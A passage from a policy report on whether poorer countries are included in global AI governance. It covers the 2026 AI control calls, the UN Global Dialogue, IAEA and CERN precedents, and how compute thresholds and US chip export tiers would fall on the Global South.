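| High | 15: Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Latvia, Netherlands, Norway, Singapore, Spain, United Arab Emirates | 6: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Netherlands, Norway |
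| Upper middle | 4: Kazakhstan, Moldova, South Africa, Türkiye | None |
| Lower middle | 1: Kenya | None |
| Low | None | None |

Three-quarters of the countries behind the Call for Control are rich, and more than half are European. No leader from Latin America, the Caribbean or South Asia signed. A day later the Dutch government published its own copy. In *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, Stanciuc (2026) counted 21 countries on that copy and listed the major AI powers that had not signed: the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India.

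A country's absence from this list is weak evidence that it was excluded. The statement remains open to endorsement by any leader, and India, which had hosted a summit seven months earlier, had the standing to join. The signatories also asked for several things that Southern critics want. They said oversight should not widen the gap in access to AI's benefits, and that countries in every region should have scientific capacity and trusted evaluation. Although the group was mostly wealthy, it asked for an institution that all UN members would help to create.

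The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security had a narrower group of signatories. President Emmanuel Macron hosted the meeting on 9 November, and around 50 people joined by video. According to Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026), six countries and ten companies signed, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and the French developer Mistral. All of the countries except France had already backed the Call for Control. Kenya, South Africa and the other middle-income countries that had signed the Call for Control did not sign the Paris Call.

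The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) gives critics of exclusion their clearest recent example. In it, policymakers, researchers and developers commit to building a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, with shared technical standards. If regulators in Nairobi or Dhaka later adopt that framework because no other exists, they will be using rules begun by six rich governments and ten companies headquartered in high-income countries.

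Even so, the framework is far from certain to have much force. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the discussion, but the United States did not sign, and neither did China, Google or Meta. The French safety group CeSIA complained that the declaration was too weak, and the signatories did not agree on any shared limits to risk.

### The UN's larger meeting

Attendance was much higher at the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports more than 3,000 participants, including over 60 ministers, and delegations from 163 countries. The General Assembly had created the Dialogue in August 2025 for all governments to discuss AI with companies, researchers and civil society. Egriselda López of El Salvador and Rein Tammsaar of Estonia co-chaired it, according to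 the United Nations (2026).

By the advisory body's figures, 75 countries had joined at least one of the seven initiatives in 2024 and 118 had joined none. Even if all 75 came to Geneva, about 88 of the delegations there must have come from the other 118, so most of those countries were present. Many of them had probably signed the Paris or New Delhi texts in the meantime, so not all were new to AI diplomacy.

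In his opening speech, which the UN released as *Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety, Human Rights*, Guterres told delegates that for the first time "every country has a seat at the table", but about 30 member states did not attend.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI presented its preliminary report at the same meeting. According to the South Centre, the General Assembly had approved the panel's 40 members in February by 117 votes to 2, with 2 abstentions; the other 72 member states did not take part in the vote. Members serve three-year terms in a personal capacity and do not speak for their governments. They elected the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa as co-chairs. Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026) notes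 that the panel finished the report in three months, which is quick for a UN body.

### Who drafts, pays, tests and refuses

A delegate can attend every session without affecting the outcome. Okolo and Raji argue that countries should count as included only if they have a significant role in originating agreements, not if they are just invited to the sidelines or to sign finished texts.

Signatures can understate or overstate a country's part in writing the rules. Argentina, Costa Rica, Mexico, Peru and Uruguay helped negotiate the Council of Europe's AI convention, the first binding international treaty on AI, but none of its 16 signatories by July 2025 were from the Global Majority. Counting only signatures would leave out those five governments, and might credit a country that signed some other declaration the day it appeared without having helped draft it.

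Southern diplomats have also shaped the UN's new bodies. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?* that Tony Oweke, formerly digital adviser to Kenya's UN mission, helped secure both the scientific panel and the Dialogue. But neither body can make rules. The Dialogue ended with a summary by its co-chairs, and Oweke says the first chance to give the two bodies "more teeth" will be a review in 2027 or 2028. Before then, any member state may put a resolution to the General Assembly, as the United States and China have both done on AI.

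Guterres told the Geneva meeting that private investment in AI infrastructure had approached half a trillion dollars the year before, and called public investment in developing countries' AI capacity "a rounding error" by comparison. In February he had asked for a $3 billion global fund, about 0.6% of the private figure, to pay for skills, data and affordable computing power in those countries (Digital Watch, *Keynote-António Guterres*, 2026). In July he was still preparing the formal recommendations for the General Assembly.

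Access to evidence is a subtler source of power. The scientific panel's mandate is to synthesise existing research. Its members can read what companies and testing institutes release, but the mandate gives them no right to enter a laboratory and run their own experiments. Experts from Manila and Montreal are equals on the panel, but both depend on what companies are willing to disclose. Macron raised a similar worry at the General Assembly in September, arguing that every region should be able to audit the models it uses "rather than depend on a handful of private actors" (quoted in Global Times, *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly*, 2026).

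Stokel-Walker also reports Oweke's complaint that technology companies urge governments to unite on AI safety but have "failed to show up in any meaningful ways" when the UN discusses it. That may be a little harsh, since people from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia sit on a commission that the UN's telecommunications agency launched in July, and Sam Altman was due to brief the Security Council in September. Still, companies can choose what to disclose in a briefing, which they could not do in an inspection.

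The gap in influence between countries is widest when one of them refuses to cooperate. In the same General Assembly debate, Global Times reports, President Donald Trump said his country rejected any "globalist scheme" for controlling AI. Because several of the leading frontier developers are American, a US refusal can defeat a worldwide limit on training whatever the other 192 members decide, while a Kenyan refusal would not change any large training run. Under the certification scheme that Trager and colleagues proposed, a country that refused might even lose access to chips and export markets. Nighat Dad, a Pakistani digital rights lawyer, told Stokel-Walker that only a few companies, and the governments of the countries where they are based, can slow AI development. She thinks the UN's job is to ensure that the rest of the world is more than the track on which others race.

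### The defence of small groups

Defenders of small groups argue first that they act faster. Guterres convened his advisory body in October 2023, and the Dialogue it recommended first met nearly three years later. By contrast, the Norwegian-Finnish call and the Paris declaration came seven weeks apart. Scher and colleagues also kept their treaty's council small for the sake of speed.

The other argument is that only a few states host frontier developers, so a limit on training works if those states accept and enforce it. On this view, signatures from another 150 states would not slow any training run, and a universal negotiation mostly gives more governments a chance to delay or to trade their consent for something unrelated.

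A third defence, which applies to groups of any size, is that many overlapping groups can try different things and respond faster to new risks. Brookings' *Network architecture for global AI policy* argues that it is premature to consolidate AI governance in one place, and that today's scattered efforts best suit a complex technology that changes quickly. But this argument supports having several forums, none of which controls the rest, rather than a single club that sets terms for everyone outside it.

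The autumn calls also show a weakness in the first two arguments. If a small group is justified because it brings together the states that control the technology, neither call meets that standard, since the United States and China signed neither. The organisers moved quickly by assembling governments that already agreed. They still had to persuade the United States and China, whose consent mattered most, and leaving out Bangladesh or Bolivia had not made that easier.

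Critics reply that these groups' decisions also affect people outside them. IISD's *Secretary-General's Advisory Body Makes Proposals to Govern AI for Humanity* quotes a UN press release warning that AI's impacts "risk being imposed on most people" who had no say in the decisions. Podar and colleagues compare this to the toxic waste trade of the 1980s and 1990s, when companies in rich countries shipped hazardous waste to poorer ones with weaker environmental laws, until governments adopted the Basel Convention to control the trade. AI companies could likewise take their riskiest products wherever the rules are weakest. Podar and colleagues add that governments are less likely to comply with an agreement they regard as Western or neo-colonial, and that a gap in one country can put the others at risk.

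Whether excluded governments need a vote depends on what the others are deciding. If the United States and China agreed to slow their own AI laboratories, the direct burden would fall on those laboratories, and it would be odd to make the agreement wait for every other government. Excluded governments have a much stronger claim when a group decides which countries may buy advanced chips. They also have a much stronger claim when it decides which languages and uses a safety test must cover, because hosting a frontier developer gives a government no special knowledge of whether a model is safe in a Bangladeshi clinic.

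Guterres wants the wider membership involved in that second kind of decision. On 24 November he told the Security Council that countries should use the Dialogue and the panel to agree common baselines for frontier systems and common methods for verifying risks, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that a day earlier, at a summit in Barbados, he had urged member states to develop a multilateral framework within a year. The Dialogue has only one session in that year, in New York in May 2027.

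## What do the IAEA and CERN precedents show about latecomers?

Governments that take up Guterres's call can judge a new arrangement against older ones. AI proposals most often invoke the IAEA and CERN, which have both dealt with latecomers for about seventy years. The IAEA polices a treaty that lets five states keep nuclear weapons and bars all other members from having them. CERN runs shared machines for its members and has no policing powers.

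### The bargain of 1968

The IAEA is older than the treaty. It opened in 1957, after President Eisenhower proposed an agency to spread civilian nuclear technology, and at first it inspected only the projects it assisted and the arrangements that states had asked it to check. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 made inspection a standing duty for states without nuclear weapons. Four of the eleven articles in UNODA's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, the text on the website of the UN's disarmament office, contain the main bargain:

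- Article II: states without nuclear weapons promise not to make or acquire them.
- Article III: those states accept IAEA safeguards, the accounting and inspections that check whether anyone has diverted nuclear material to weapons. Exporters may sell them nuclear material and specialised equipment only under safeguards.
- Article IV: all parties keep an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy and undertake to help each other with equipment, materials and information.
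- Article VI: all parties, including the armed ones, must negotiate "in good faith" towards ending the arms race and disarming.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty defines the duties of states without nuclear weapons much more precisely than those of states with them. A state that joins without weapons must start negotiating its inspection agreement at once and bring it into force within eighteen months. Article VI, which covers disarmament, has no deadline and no inspectors, and Article III does not require the nuclear-armed states to open their own facilities to inspection.

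Article IX also defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, which covers the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. No state that arrived later can qualify unless the treaty is amended, which requires the consent of all five and of every party that sits on the IAEA's Board at the time.

States without nuclear weapons had some leverage at first, because the Non-Proliferation Treaty came up for renewal after 25 years. They could withhold renewal if they were dissatisfied with what the nuclear-armed states had done about disarmament under Article VI. They lost that option in 1995, when the parties extended the treaty indefinitely. A member can still leave on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests.

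### Who sits on the IAEA's Board

Every member state belongs to the IAEA's General Conference, which meets once a year. A smaller Board of Governors runs the agency between meetings, and governments have argued over its seats since before the agency existed. Mayhew (2026), in *A Long and Tiresome Journey*, reconstructs the dispute from the agency's archives. When twelve countries met in Washington in 1956 to draft the Statute, India's delegate warned that a few industrial countries would dominate the Board and create "a colonial situation as bad or worse than any" before it.

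Under the IAEA Statute, the outgoing Board designates the ten members "most advanced in the technology of atomic energy". If any of the Statute's eight regions has no member among the ten, the Board also designates the most advanced member there. In practice, this brings the total to 13. The General Conference elects the other 22 members for two-year terms, and they cannot stand for immediate re-election. Regional quotas give 15 of the 22 elected seats to Latin America, Africa, and Asia and the Pacific. In September 2026, members elected Angola, Brazil, Honduras, Kuwait, Malaysia, Mexico and Nigeria, along with New Zealand and three European states, according to Yicai's *国际原子能机构新增11个理事会成员国* (2026), a Chinese news report.

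Developing countries can therefore block some decisions. In 2009 the Board could not reach the two-thirds majority needed to choose a new director general. The Los Angeles Times' *Nuclear watchdog agency fails to elect new chief* described a hardening split at the time between industrial and developing countries. But a country such as Honduras has to leave the Board after two years, while the technological leaders can return every year.

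The test for a designated seat does not include a government's conduct. On the first Board, the seat for the most advanced state in Africa and the Middle East went to South Africa, then under apartheid. In June 2026, the EU called Russia's behaviour as a designated member "unacceptable" because of its war on Ukraine, but acknowledged that the Board had followed the Statute (EU, 2026).

African states also struggled to win the elected seats they expected. Mayhew recounts that in 1957 the General Conference passed over Morocco, despite an informal understanding among the drafters that the region would get a second seat. In 1961 it approved two more seats to correct the problem, but at the same session it again elected no African country. Ghana and Tunisia then attended as non-voting observers, which a few Board members called "second-class membership".

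The first two enlargements of the IAEA Board came into force within about three years of their adoption. A third, which members adopted in 1999 to raise the Board from 35 seats to 43, has still not done so. By 2025, 68 of the 120 states needed had accepted it, and the number needed rises as the agency gains members. The amendment also requires a list assigning every member to a region, and that list needs 90% support in both the Board and the General Conference. Twelve states belong to no regional group and so cannot stand for election to the Board.

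Mayhew finds that developing countries have generally pushed for a larger Board and that developed countries have resisted or delayed. But most IAEA members are developing countries, and many of them have not accepted the amendment either, so this resistance can't be the whole explanation. Regional rivalries have also obstructed the amendment. In 1998, the Arab states would not accept Israel in their area before there was peace in the Middle East. Designers who plan to start an AI agency with a small board and widen it later should expect both obstacles.

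### Paying for inspection and for assistance

The IAEA's Statute requires members to help pay for safeguards, on a scale based on the one the UN uses for its dues. A member that falls two years behind can lose its vote. Most of the money for technical cooperation projects, which range from cancer treatment to water management, comes from a separate fund that members pay into voluntarily. The fund has an annual target, €98 million for 2027, but the agency cannot compel members to meet it.

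Rich states therefore have assured funding for inspection, the service they care about most, while developing states depend on goodwill to fund their projects. The difference is a little smaller in practice, because the compulsory budget pays many of the staff who run the projects, and inspection is also short of money. The G-77 and China (2026), a coalition of more than 130 developing countries, complained in February that both budgets were too low and that the agency would not adjust its 2027 budget for rising prices.

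The coalition's other requests at the IAEA have changed little in recent years. In November 2025 the G-77 and China (2025) called technical cooperation the "primary vehicle" for the agency's duty to spread peaceful uses of nuclear technology. In statements to the Board in March 2025 and March 2026, the coalition asked for more transfer of equipment and know-how, and more experts from developing countries on the teams that review nuclear safety (G-77 and China, 2025, 2026). It also asked states to stop refusing or delaying shipments of radioactive material, which hospitals need for treatment.

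More than thirty countries are starting nuclear power programmes, and some are interested in small modular reactors, a newer and more compact design. The coalition insists that safety and security considerations for these reactors must not become "preconditions" for peaceful use, a request that reads much like an argument about AI. It wants help with safety but fears that a supplier will use safety as a reason not to sell. The March statements include a request for equitable access to AI in nuclear work on the same grounds.

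Nearly sixty years after Article IV, developing countries are still asking for what it promised, but they are asking as members of the IAEA, and they value what it provides. In the 2026 statement, they note that the agency helped 34 countries with nuclear legislation in 2025 and ran 50 safety reviews, and they ask for more of both.

A former IAEA official writes in Envoy's *The Illusion of Inclusion* that developing countries had senior staff at the agency, but many of these countries had too few trained scientists at home to use what it offered. Talented students left for Northern universities, and weak research funding gave them little reason to return. The official sees the same pattern in the UN's scientific panel on AI. By the official's count, more than two-thirds of its members are from the Global North or also hold a Northern nationality. This weakens the panel's claim to represent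 every region, although dual nationality doesn't show what a scientist knows about the country they came from.

### "Nuclear apartheid"

India called for a non-discriminatory treaty in 1965, and in 1968 it refused to sign the resulting Non-Proliferation Treaty. In 1974 it tested a nuclear device, using plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The major exporters, including the Soviet Union, responded by meeting in London to agree on common conditions for nuclear sales. Their Nuclear Suppliers Group published its guidelines in 1978, and since 1992 it has required buyers without recognised weapons status to accept inspection of all their nuclear facilities.

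The Nuclear Suppliers Group is a club whose members set rules for buyers by consensus among themselves, and no treaty gives buyers a vote. Many developing countries objected that suppliers were adding conditions to Article IV of the Non-Proliferation Treaty without negotiating with them. Argentina, South Africa, Brazil and Mexico later joined, so the group did not stay entirely Northern, but these countries had nuclear industries of their own.

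India tested nuclear weapons again in May 1998, and a few months later Jaswant Singh, an adviser to its prime minister, defended the decision in an American journal. In *Against Nuclear Apartheid*, Singh (1998) argues that India lacked the nuclear protection that most of the world had. The United States, Russia and most of Europe had their own weapons or an ally's, and China had its own. American weapons protected Japan, South Korea, Australasia and, in Singh's view, Latin America. Only Africa and southern Asia had no such protection, and India also had two nuclear-armed neighbours. Singh calls these unequal standards of security "a sort of international nuclear apartheid".

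Singh also argues that the treaty's indefinite extension in 1995 left India to either accept permanent inferiority or act. Until then, India had kept the option of building a bomb without openly taking it up, partly because the treaty still had an end date and the armed states might yet disarm. The extension, Singh writes, made those states' weapons legitimate for good. A country that had expected to catch up lawfully, or to see the leaders give up their advantage, could no longer expect either.

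The inequality is hard to dispute, but whether it justified India's nuclear tests is less clear. An essay in Himal Southasian, a regional magazine, replied that the nuclear threat to India had been falling before the tests, and that the government had broken with its own doctrine that nuclear deterrence was "abhorrent". The Arms Control Association's *Indian Ambitions and the Limits of American Influence* attributes the tests to a new consensus among Indian leaders that the weapons were essential to security, and to a public "thirst for international recognition". Pakistan tested its own weapons within three weeks, leaving India with an openly nuclear rival. The argument from unequal security would also justify a bomb for almost any state that lacks a protector.

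In 2008, after pressure from the United States, the Nuclear Suppliers Group exempted India from its rule that importing states accept inspection of all their nuclear facilities. India put its civilian reactors under safeguards, kept its military ones out, and did not have to sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The exemption gave India access to the nuclear trade that Article IV of the treaty promises to states that renounce nuclear weapons. Pakistan asked for similar treatment and did not get it.

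India's exemption shows that outsiders are not all treated alike. India had a large market, and Washington wanted it as a partner against China. Most countries in the Global South have neither advantage, so rules that were relaxed for India would probably be applied much more strictly to Bolivia or Malawi. South African officials, whose country had built six bombs and dismantled them, probably wondered what it had gained compared with India, which kept its weapons.

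### What states without bombs gained

In 1963 President Kennedy feared that between 15 and 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. More than sixty years later, nine have them. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) recognises five of these as nuclear-weapon states. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. The treaty has 191 parties, according to the United Nations' *Eleventh NPT Review Conference* (2026).

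Nobody can say how much of this the treaty achieved, because bombs are expensive, and American pressure and protection also discouraged several allies, including South Korea and Taiwan, from building them. But inspection helped, because a government that would rather not spend money on a bomb can hold back more easily if it can check that its neighbour is doing the same. Brazil and Argentina, both of which had worked on sensitive nuclear technology under military rule, set up a joint agency in 1991 to inspect each other.

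Southern governments did much of this work on their own initiative. Latin American states opened the Treaty of Tlatelolco for signature in 1967, a year before the NPT, to create a nuclear-weapon-free zone. They later won binding promises from all five recognised nuclear powers not to use nuclear weapons against them, which the NPT does not provide. African states, in the other region that Singh's map left unprotected, collectively chose to give up nuclear weapons through the Treaty of Pelindaba, which opened for signature in 1996, two years before Singh's essay.

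In 2017, 122 states voted for a treaty banning nuclear weapons. Most were from the Global South, and Brazil, Mexico, Nigeria and South Africa were among the leaders of the campaign. These governments shared India's objection to a permanent class of armed states, but instead of effectively joining that class, as India had, they sought to ban the weapons for every country. None of the nine nuclear-armed states has signed the treaty, so it binds only countries without nuclear weapons.

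The nuclear-armed states' record on Article VI remains the critics' best evidence. The treaty's review conference in May 2026 was the third in a row to end without agreement. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) reports that the immediate dispute was between the United States and Iran. The five recognised powers also disagreed about one another's arsenals, but they worked together to remove specific disarmament commitments from the draft. Brazil, Egypt, Mexico, South Africa, Ireland and New Zealand said afterwards that they had expected more flexibility from the armed states, given how much others had shown.

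A government deciding whether to accept limits on AI could conclude from this that an unequal treaty can still make weaker countries safer. It could also conclude that a promise by the leading countries to restrain themselves later is worth very little if it comes with no deadline or inspections.

### CERN as a latecomers' laboratory

CERN began as an effort to catch up. After the Second World War, European physicists were leaving to work on larger accelerators in the United States, and the twelve founding governments wanted to give them a reason to stay. By the time physicists at CERN found the Higgs boson in 2012, the United States had abandoned a larger machine in Texas, and American physicists were going to CERN to use its accelerator. But the founding countries were not typical latecomers, because they already had strong universities and industries and were close to one another.

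A new member can join CERN only with the unanimous approval of its council. For its first half-century, CERN admitted only European states. It opened full membership to other regions in 2010. Israel joined in 2014 and was still the only member outside Europe when Slovenia became the 25th member in 2025. Pakistan, India and Brazil became associate members in 2015, 2017 and 2024. Associates pay at least a tenth of what full membership would cost them, and their companies can bid for some contracts, but they have no vote on the council.

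Each full member of CERN has one vote, whatever it pays, and its contribution is based on national income averaged over recent years. This is fair to small, poorer countries but less so to large ones, because the formula uses total national income and ignores population. India's economy is about as large as Britain's, so full membership would cost India roughly what it costs Britain, although the average Indian is far poorer. The UN scale that guides IAEA contributions gives a discount to countries with low income per head. An AI laboratory that wanted large developing countries as full members would do better to copy that scale than CERN's.

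CERN shares its scientific results with non-members for free. Its founding convention rules out military work and requires the laboratory to publish its results or make them generally available. In 1993 CERN also gave away the software for the World Wide Web, which one of its staff had invented. Thousands of visiting researchers from non-member countries work on its experiments, but a researcher usually needs a home university that can pay for travel and contribute to the upkeep of the detectors. The countries with the fewest physicists gain least from this openness, much as the former IAEA official found in Vienna.

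SESAME, a research centre in Jordan that opened in 2017, also follows CERN's model. It began with parts of an old German accelerator, and its members include Egypt, Iran, Israel, Pakistan and the Palestinian Authority. It is small and chronically short of money, but its members run it themselves.

CERN's openness also depends on politics. In November 2024 the organization ended its cooperation agreements with Russia over the invasion of Ukraine, and hundreds of scientists at Russian institutes lost their access, though Russia still had accelerators at home.

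### An open laboratory or the only one

If governments built an AI laboratory on CERN's actual terms, as Chatham House and others have suggested, a latecomer country could send researchers to use chips it could not buy. It could also study frontier models that companies now keep private and ask for tests in its own languages. It would give up only its fee and perhaps some of its best graduates. If dissatisfied, it could stop paying and spend the money at home.

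An AI safety laboratory would find it hard to keep CERN's terms. CERN can publish everything partly because discoveries like the Higgs boson have few practical uses. A laboratory that discovered how to make a model far more capable, or how to remove its safeguards, would have good reason to keep the method secret. It could share less as its members took the danger more seriously, and associates without a vote would be the first to lose access.

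The proposed MAGIC consortium would be the only lawful developer of advanced AI, but CERN never had such a monopoly. American, Japanese and Chinese physicists built accelerators while CERN was running, and CERN could not have stopped them. The closer precedent is the 1946 American plan to put dangerous nuclear work everywhere under one international authority. The Soviet Union rejected it, largely because the United States would have kept its bombs until the controls were in place. Mayhew records that the UN commission responsible for the subject debated for six years with little result before the UN dissolved it.

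For a country with no prospect of building a frontier model, joining such a consortium could be a good trade. It would give up a right it could not use in return for protection from everyone else's race and a share of the benefits. India or Brazil would risk more. They would give up a real, if distant, chance of independence for a place in an institution that might later treat them as CERN treated Russia, and by then they would have no laboratory of their own. Their decision would depend on whether their access was a legal right or a favour that the consortium's council could withdraw.

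### Where the comparisons break down

Nuclear inspectors look for plutonium and highly enriched uranium. A bomb takes kilograms of either material, and both are hard to produce and can be weighed. Inspectors could count chips in much the same way, but not trained models. Once someone has leaked or published a model's weights, an inspector can count every copy in one building and still know nothing about the copies elsewhere.

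Latecomers to AI also benefit from being able to copy models. A ministry in Nairobi can download an open-weight model, whereas enriched uranium has to be physically supplied, which let a handful of exporters decide which countries had reactors. A supplier group for AI would have much less control over existing models than over future ones.

The most serious difference concerns Article IV, which could promise peaceful nuclear technology to states that gave up the bomb because a country can generate nuclear power without one. Even with nuclear technology, peaceful and military uses have proved hard to separate, since a plant that enriches uranium for reactors can also enrich it for weapons. Iran's mission to the UN in Vienna (2026) claims a right to the whole fuel cycle and accuses a group of states of demonising it. The IAEA Board has found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement, and in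 June 2025 the United States and Israel bombed nuclear sites that were under safeguards. The IAEA (2025) reported that by November inspectors had returned to many of the undamaged facilities but still lacked full access.

It may be impossible to separate beneficial from harmful AI at the level of the model, because a system that finds a flaw in a hospital's software so that staff can fix it can find the same flaw for a thief. A state that renounced nuclear weapons gave up very little of use in peacetime, but one that renounced the most capable AI might also lose better medicine, engineering and schooling. Regulators could instead control particular uses, or who has access to a model, but they would then have to monitor millions of users, whereas the IAEA monitors facilities.

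Both precedents are harder to apply to AI because companies build the frontier models. Governments owned the bombs and pay for CERN, so they could make promises about them directly. With AI, a government would first have to bind its own firms. The private investment in AI infrastructure that Guterres cited in July is also a few hundred times CERN's annual budget, which is less than two billion Swiss francs. A public laboratory on CERN's budget could do useful safety research and train people from many countries, but it could not keep pace with the companies in building frontier models.

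The AI proposals improve on the NPT in one respect, by restraining the leading states from the start. The NPT let the five armed states keep their weapons and committed them only to negotiate on disarmament. The compute treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted would bar its American and Chinese sponsors from training larger models as soon as it took effect. They would keep their existing models and most of the world's chips, so the starting positions would be far from equal. But inspectors would check the leaders' compliance first, and a latecomer could see the result before it gave up much itself.

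## Whom would limits on chips and training runs bind?

A compute treaty would restrain American and Chinese companies first, but its terms would apply equally to a university in Accra that wanted to train its own model. Whether the treaty affected the university in practice would depend on how high the limit was and how much the university could spend.

### Who makes the chips and who hosts them

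Chips are convenient to regulate because very few companies can make them. According to Scher and colleagues, the American company Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips, and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures about 90% of the most advanced processors that go into them. ASML in the Netherlands is the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits. Two or three companies dominate the fast memory the chips also need. A handful of governments could therefore count nearly every new AI chip as it left the factory, apart from those China makes for itself.

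Big installations are also hard to hide. An H100, the Nvidia chip Scher and colleagues use as their reference, draws about 700 watts, so 100,000 of them need 70 megawatts before cooling. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find a site with 10,000 chips. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100.

Most countries host very few of these chips. Oxford researchers counted the places where large cloud companies rent them out, and ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports that they found 132 hubs in 33 countries. Twenty-four of those countries had chips suitable for training, and the other nine had only chips for running finished models. Brazil was the only host in South America and South Africa the only one in Africa. The Decoder's *African and South American countries are almost entirely excluded* reports 32 host countries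 from the same research and more than 150 countries with virtually no such computing power. The 2025 count covers only public clouds, so it leaves out government supercomputers and university-owned servers.

Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu, in *人工智能计算主权* ("AI Compute Sovereignty"), treat where a data centre is, who owns it and who made its chips as separate questions. A data centre in São Paulo may belong to Amazon and run on Nvidia hardware. Brazil's government can tax and inspect it, but the US government can decide which chips go into it. According to The Decoder, American companies operate 87 hubs worldwide, more than three times the number located in the United States. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (2026) puts Amazon, Microsoft and Google's share of the global cloud market at two-thirds.

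### The price of reaching a threshold

If an H100-type chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, about 40% of its theoretical peak, a training run of 10^24 FLOP takes about 694,000 chip-hours. At a rental price of $2 to $3 per chip-hour, the run costs $1.4 million to $2.1 million. Sixteen such chips would need about five years to finish it.

| Training run | Chip-hours | Rental cost | Time on 16 chips | Rule that starts here |
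|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP | 6,940 | $14,000–21,000 | 18 days | Draft treaty: inspectors must approve |
| 10^23 FLOP | 69,400 | $140,000–210,000 | 6 months | Draft treaty: ban on further training of existing models |
| 10^24 FLOP | 694,000 | $1.4–2.1 million | 5 years | Draft treaty: ban on training new models |
| 10^25 FLOP | 6.9 million | $14–21 million | 50 years | EU AI Act: extra duties |
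| 10^26 FLOP | 69 million | $140–210 million | 500 years | California's SB 53: reporting and safety duties |

These prices cover only the final run, and salaries, data and failed experiments can multiply the total cost. The times also depend on the assumptions. Scher and colleagues assume faster, less precise arithmetic and higher chip utilization, and under those assumptions 16 chips would reach 10^24 FLOP in two years.

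The thresholds in current law are high. The EU presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses "systemic risk", and requires its developer to test it and report serious incidents. California's threshold is 10^26 FLOP, and its heaviest duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI also set its threshold at 10^26 (Gupta and Reddie, *The LLM Mirage*, 2026), but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. All of these rules require paperwork and tests, and none forbids training. They apply to organisations that can spend tens or hundreds of millions of dollars on a single run, which very few organisations in the Global South can do.

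A ban at 10^24 FLOP would apply much more widely. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models above that line by mid-2025, and a national research council could raise $2 million for a run. Falcon-180B, which a government-backed institute in Abu Dhabi released in 2023, is above the line. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, or fragment of text. Falcon has 180 billion parameters and its developers trained it on 3.5 trillion tokens, which comes to about 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP. The draft treaty would have prohibited that run, which was below the EU's threshold.

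### The draft treaty and a small laboratory

The treaty's hardware rule has an even lower threshold, covering any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. A department with two standard eight-chip servers would be exempt. If it put a third in the same building, its government would have 120 days to bring all 24 chips into a declared facility. The government would also have to register the chips, update the register every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before anyone moved them.

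The owner of a small cluster might have to hand the servers to a larger data centre and use them over the internet. Scher and colleagues do not think this "overly onerous", since renting computing power from the cloud is already common. The burden would be greater in a country with no larger AI data centre, where the government would presumably have to set up a monitored one first.

A ministry in Dhaka that wanted to train a Bengali model from scratch, with eight billion parameters and two trillion tokens, would use about 10^23 FLOP and spend $140,000 to $210,000. Under the draft treaty, it would have to submit its code, give inspectors access to its data, and use only techniques on an approved list. American and Chinese inspectors would both have to be present and approve the run in writing, and either could refuse. Critics say that a few powerful states would decide for everyone, and a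 veto by two foreign governments over a $200,000 language model is a clear example.

If the ministry instead adapts an existing open-weight model of the same size, using ten billion tokens of Bengali, it needs about 5 × 10^20 FLOP. That is a twentieth of the monitoring threshold, so it would not need approval. Many public bodies would choose this route anyway because it is far cheaper. The treaty would therefore interfere much less with countries that adapt other people's models than with countries that want to build their own.

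The treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues would also let its technical body exempt medical technology, self-driving vehicles and safety tests, even above the ceiling, though the United States and China could each veto an exemption. The treaty would not restrict research on particular applications, such as diagnosis or climate modelling. Only members of the Executive Council would fund the regular budget, so a country outside the Council, such as Bangladesh, would not pay for the inspectors.

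Chip supply is less certain. Members could normally buy chips from one another, but purchases of chipmaking equipment would need the agreement of both the United States and China. The council could also cap world production of AI chips at a level that allows for replacing old chips and for "modest expansion". The article that allows this cap has no rule for dividing the chips among countries. A state with few chips to replace would have to compete with all the others for a share of the expansion.

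### The American experiment with quotas

The United States has already written a global quota system for chips. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) in the last days of the Biden presidency. It sorted countries into three tiers.

- **Partners:** Australia, Canada, Japan, New Zealand, South Korea, Taiwan and twelve European countries. Their companies could generally buy advanced chips without a licence if they certified that they would follow certain conditions.
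- **The middle tier:** about 150 countries, among them India, Brazil, Indonesia, Mexico, Nigeria, Kenya and South Africa. They faced quotas.
- **Arms-embargoed countries and Macau:** China, Russia and Iran, but also Haiti, Sudan and the Democratic Republic of Congo. The bureau would normally refuse them.

The middle tier also included Switzerland, Israel, Poland and Singapore, so the tiers did not match the North-South divide exactly. But no country in Africa, Latin America, South Asia or Southeast Asia was a partner.

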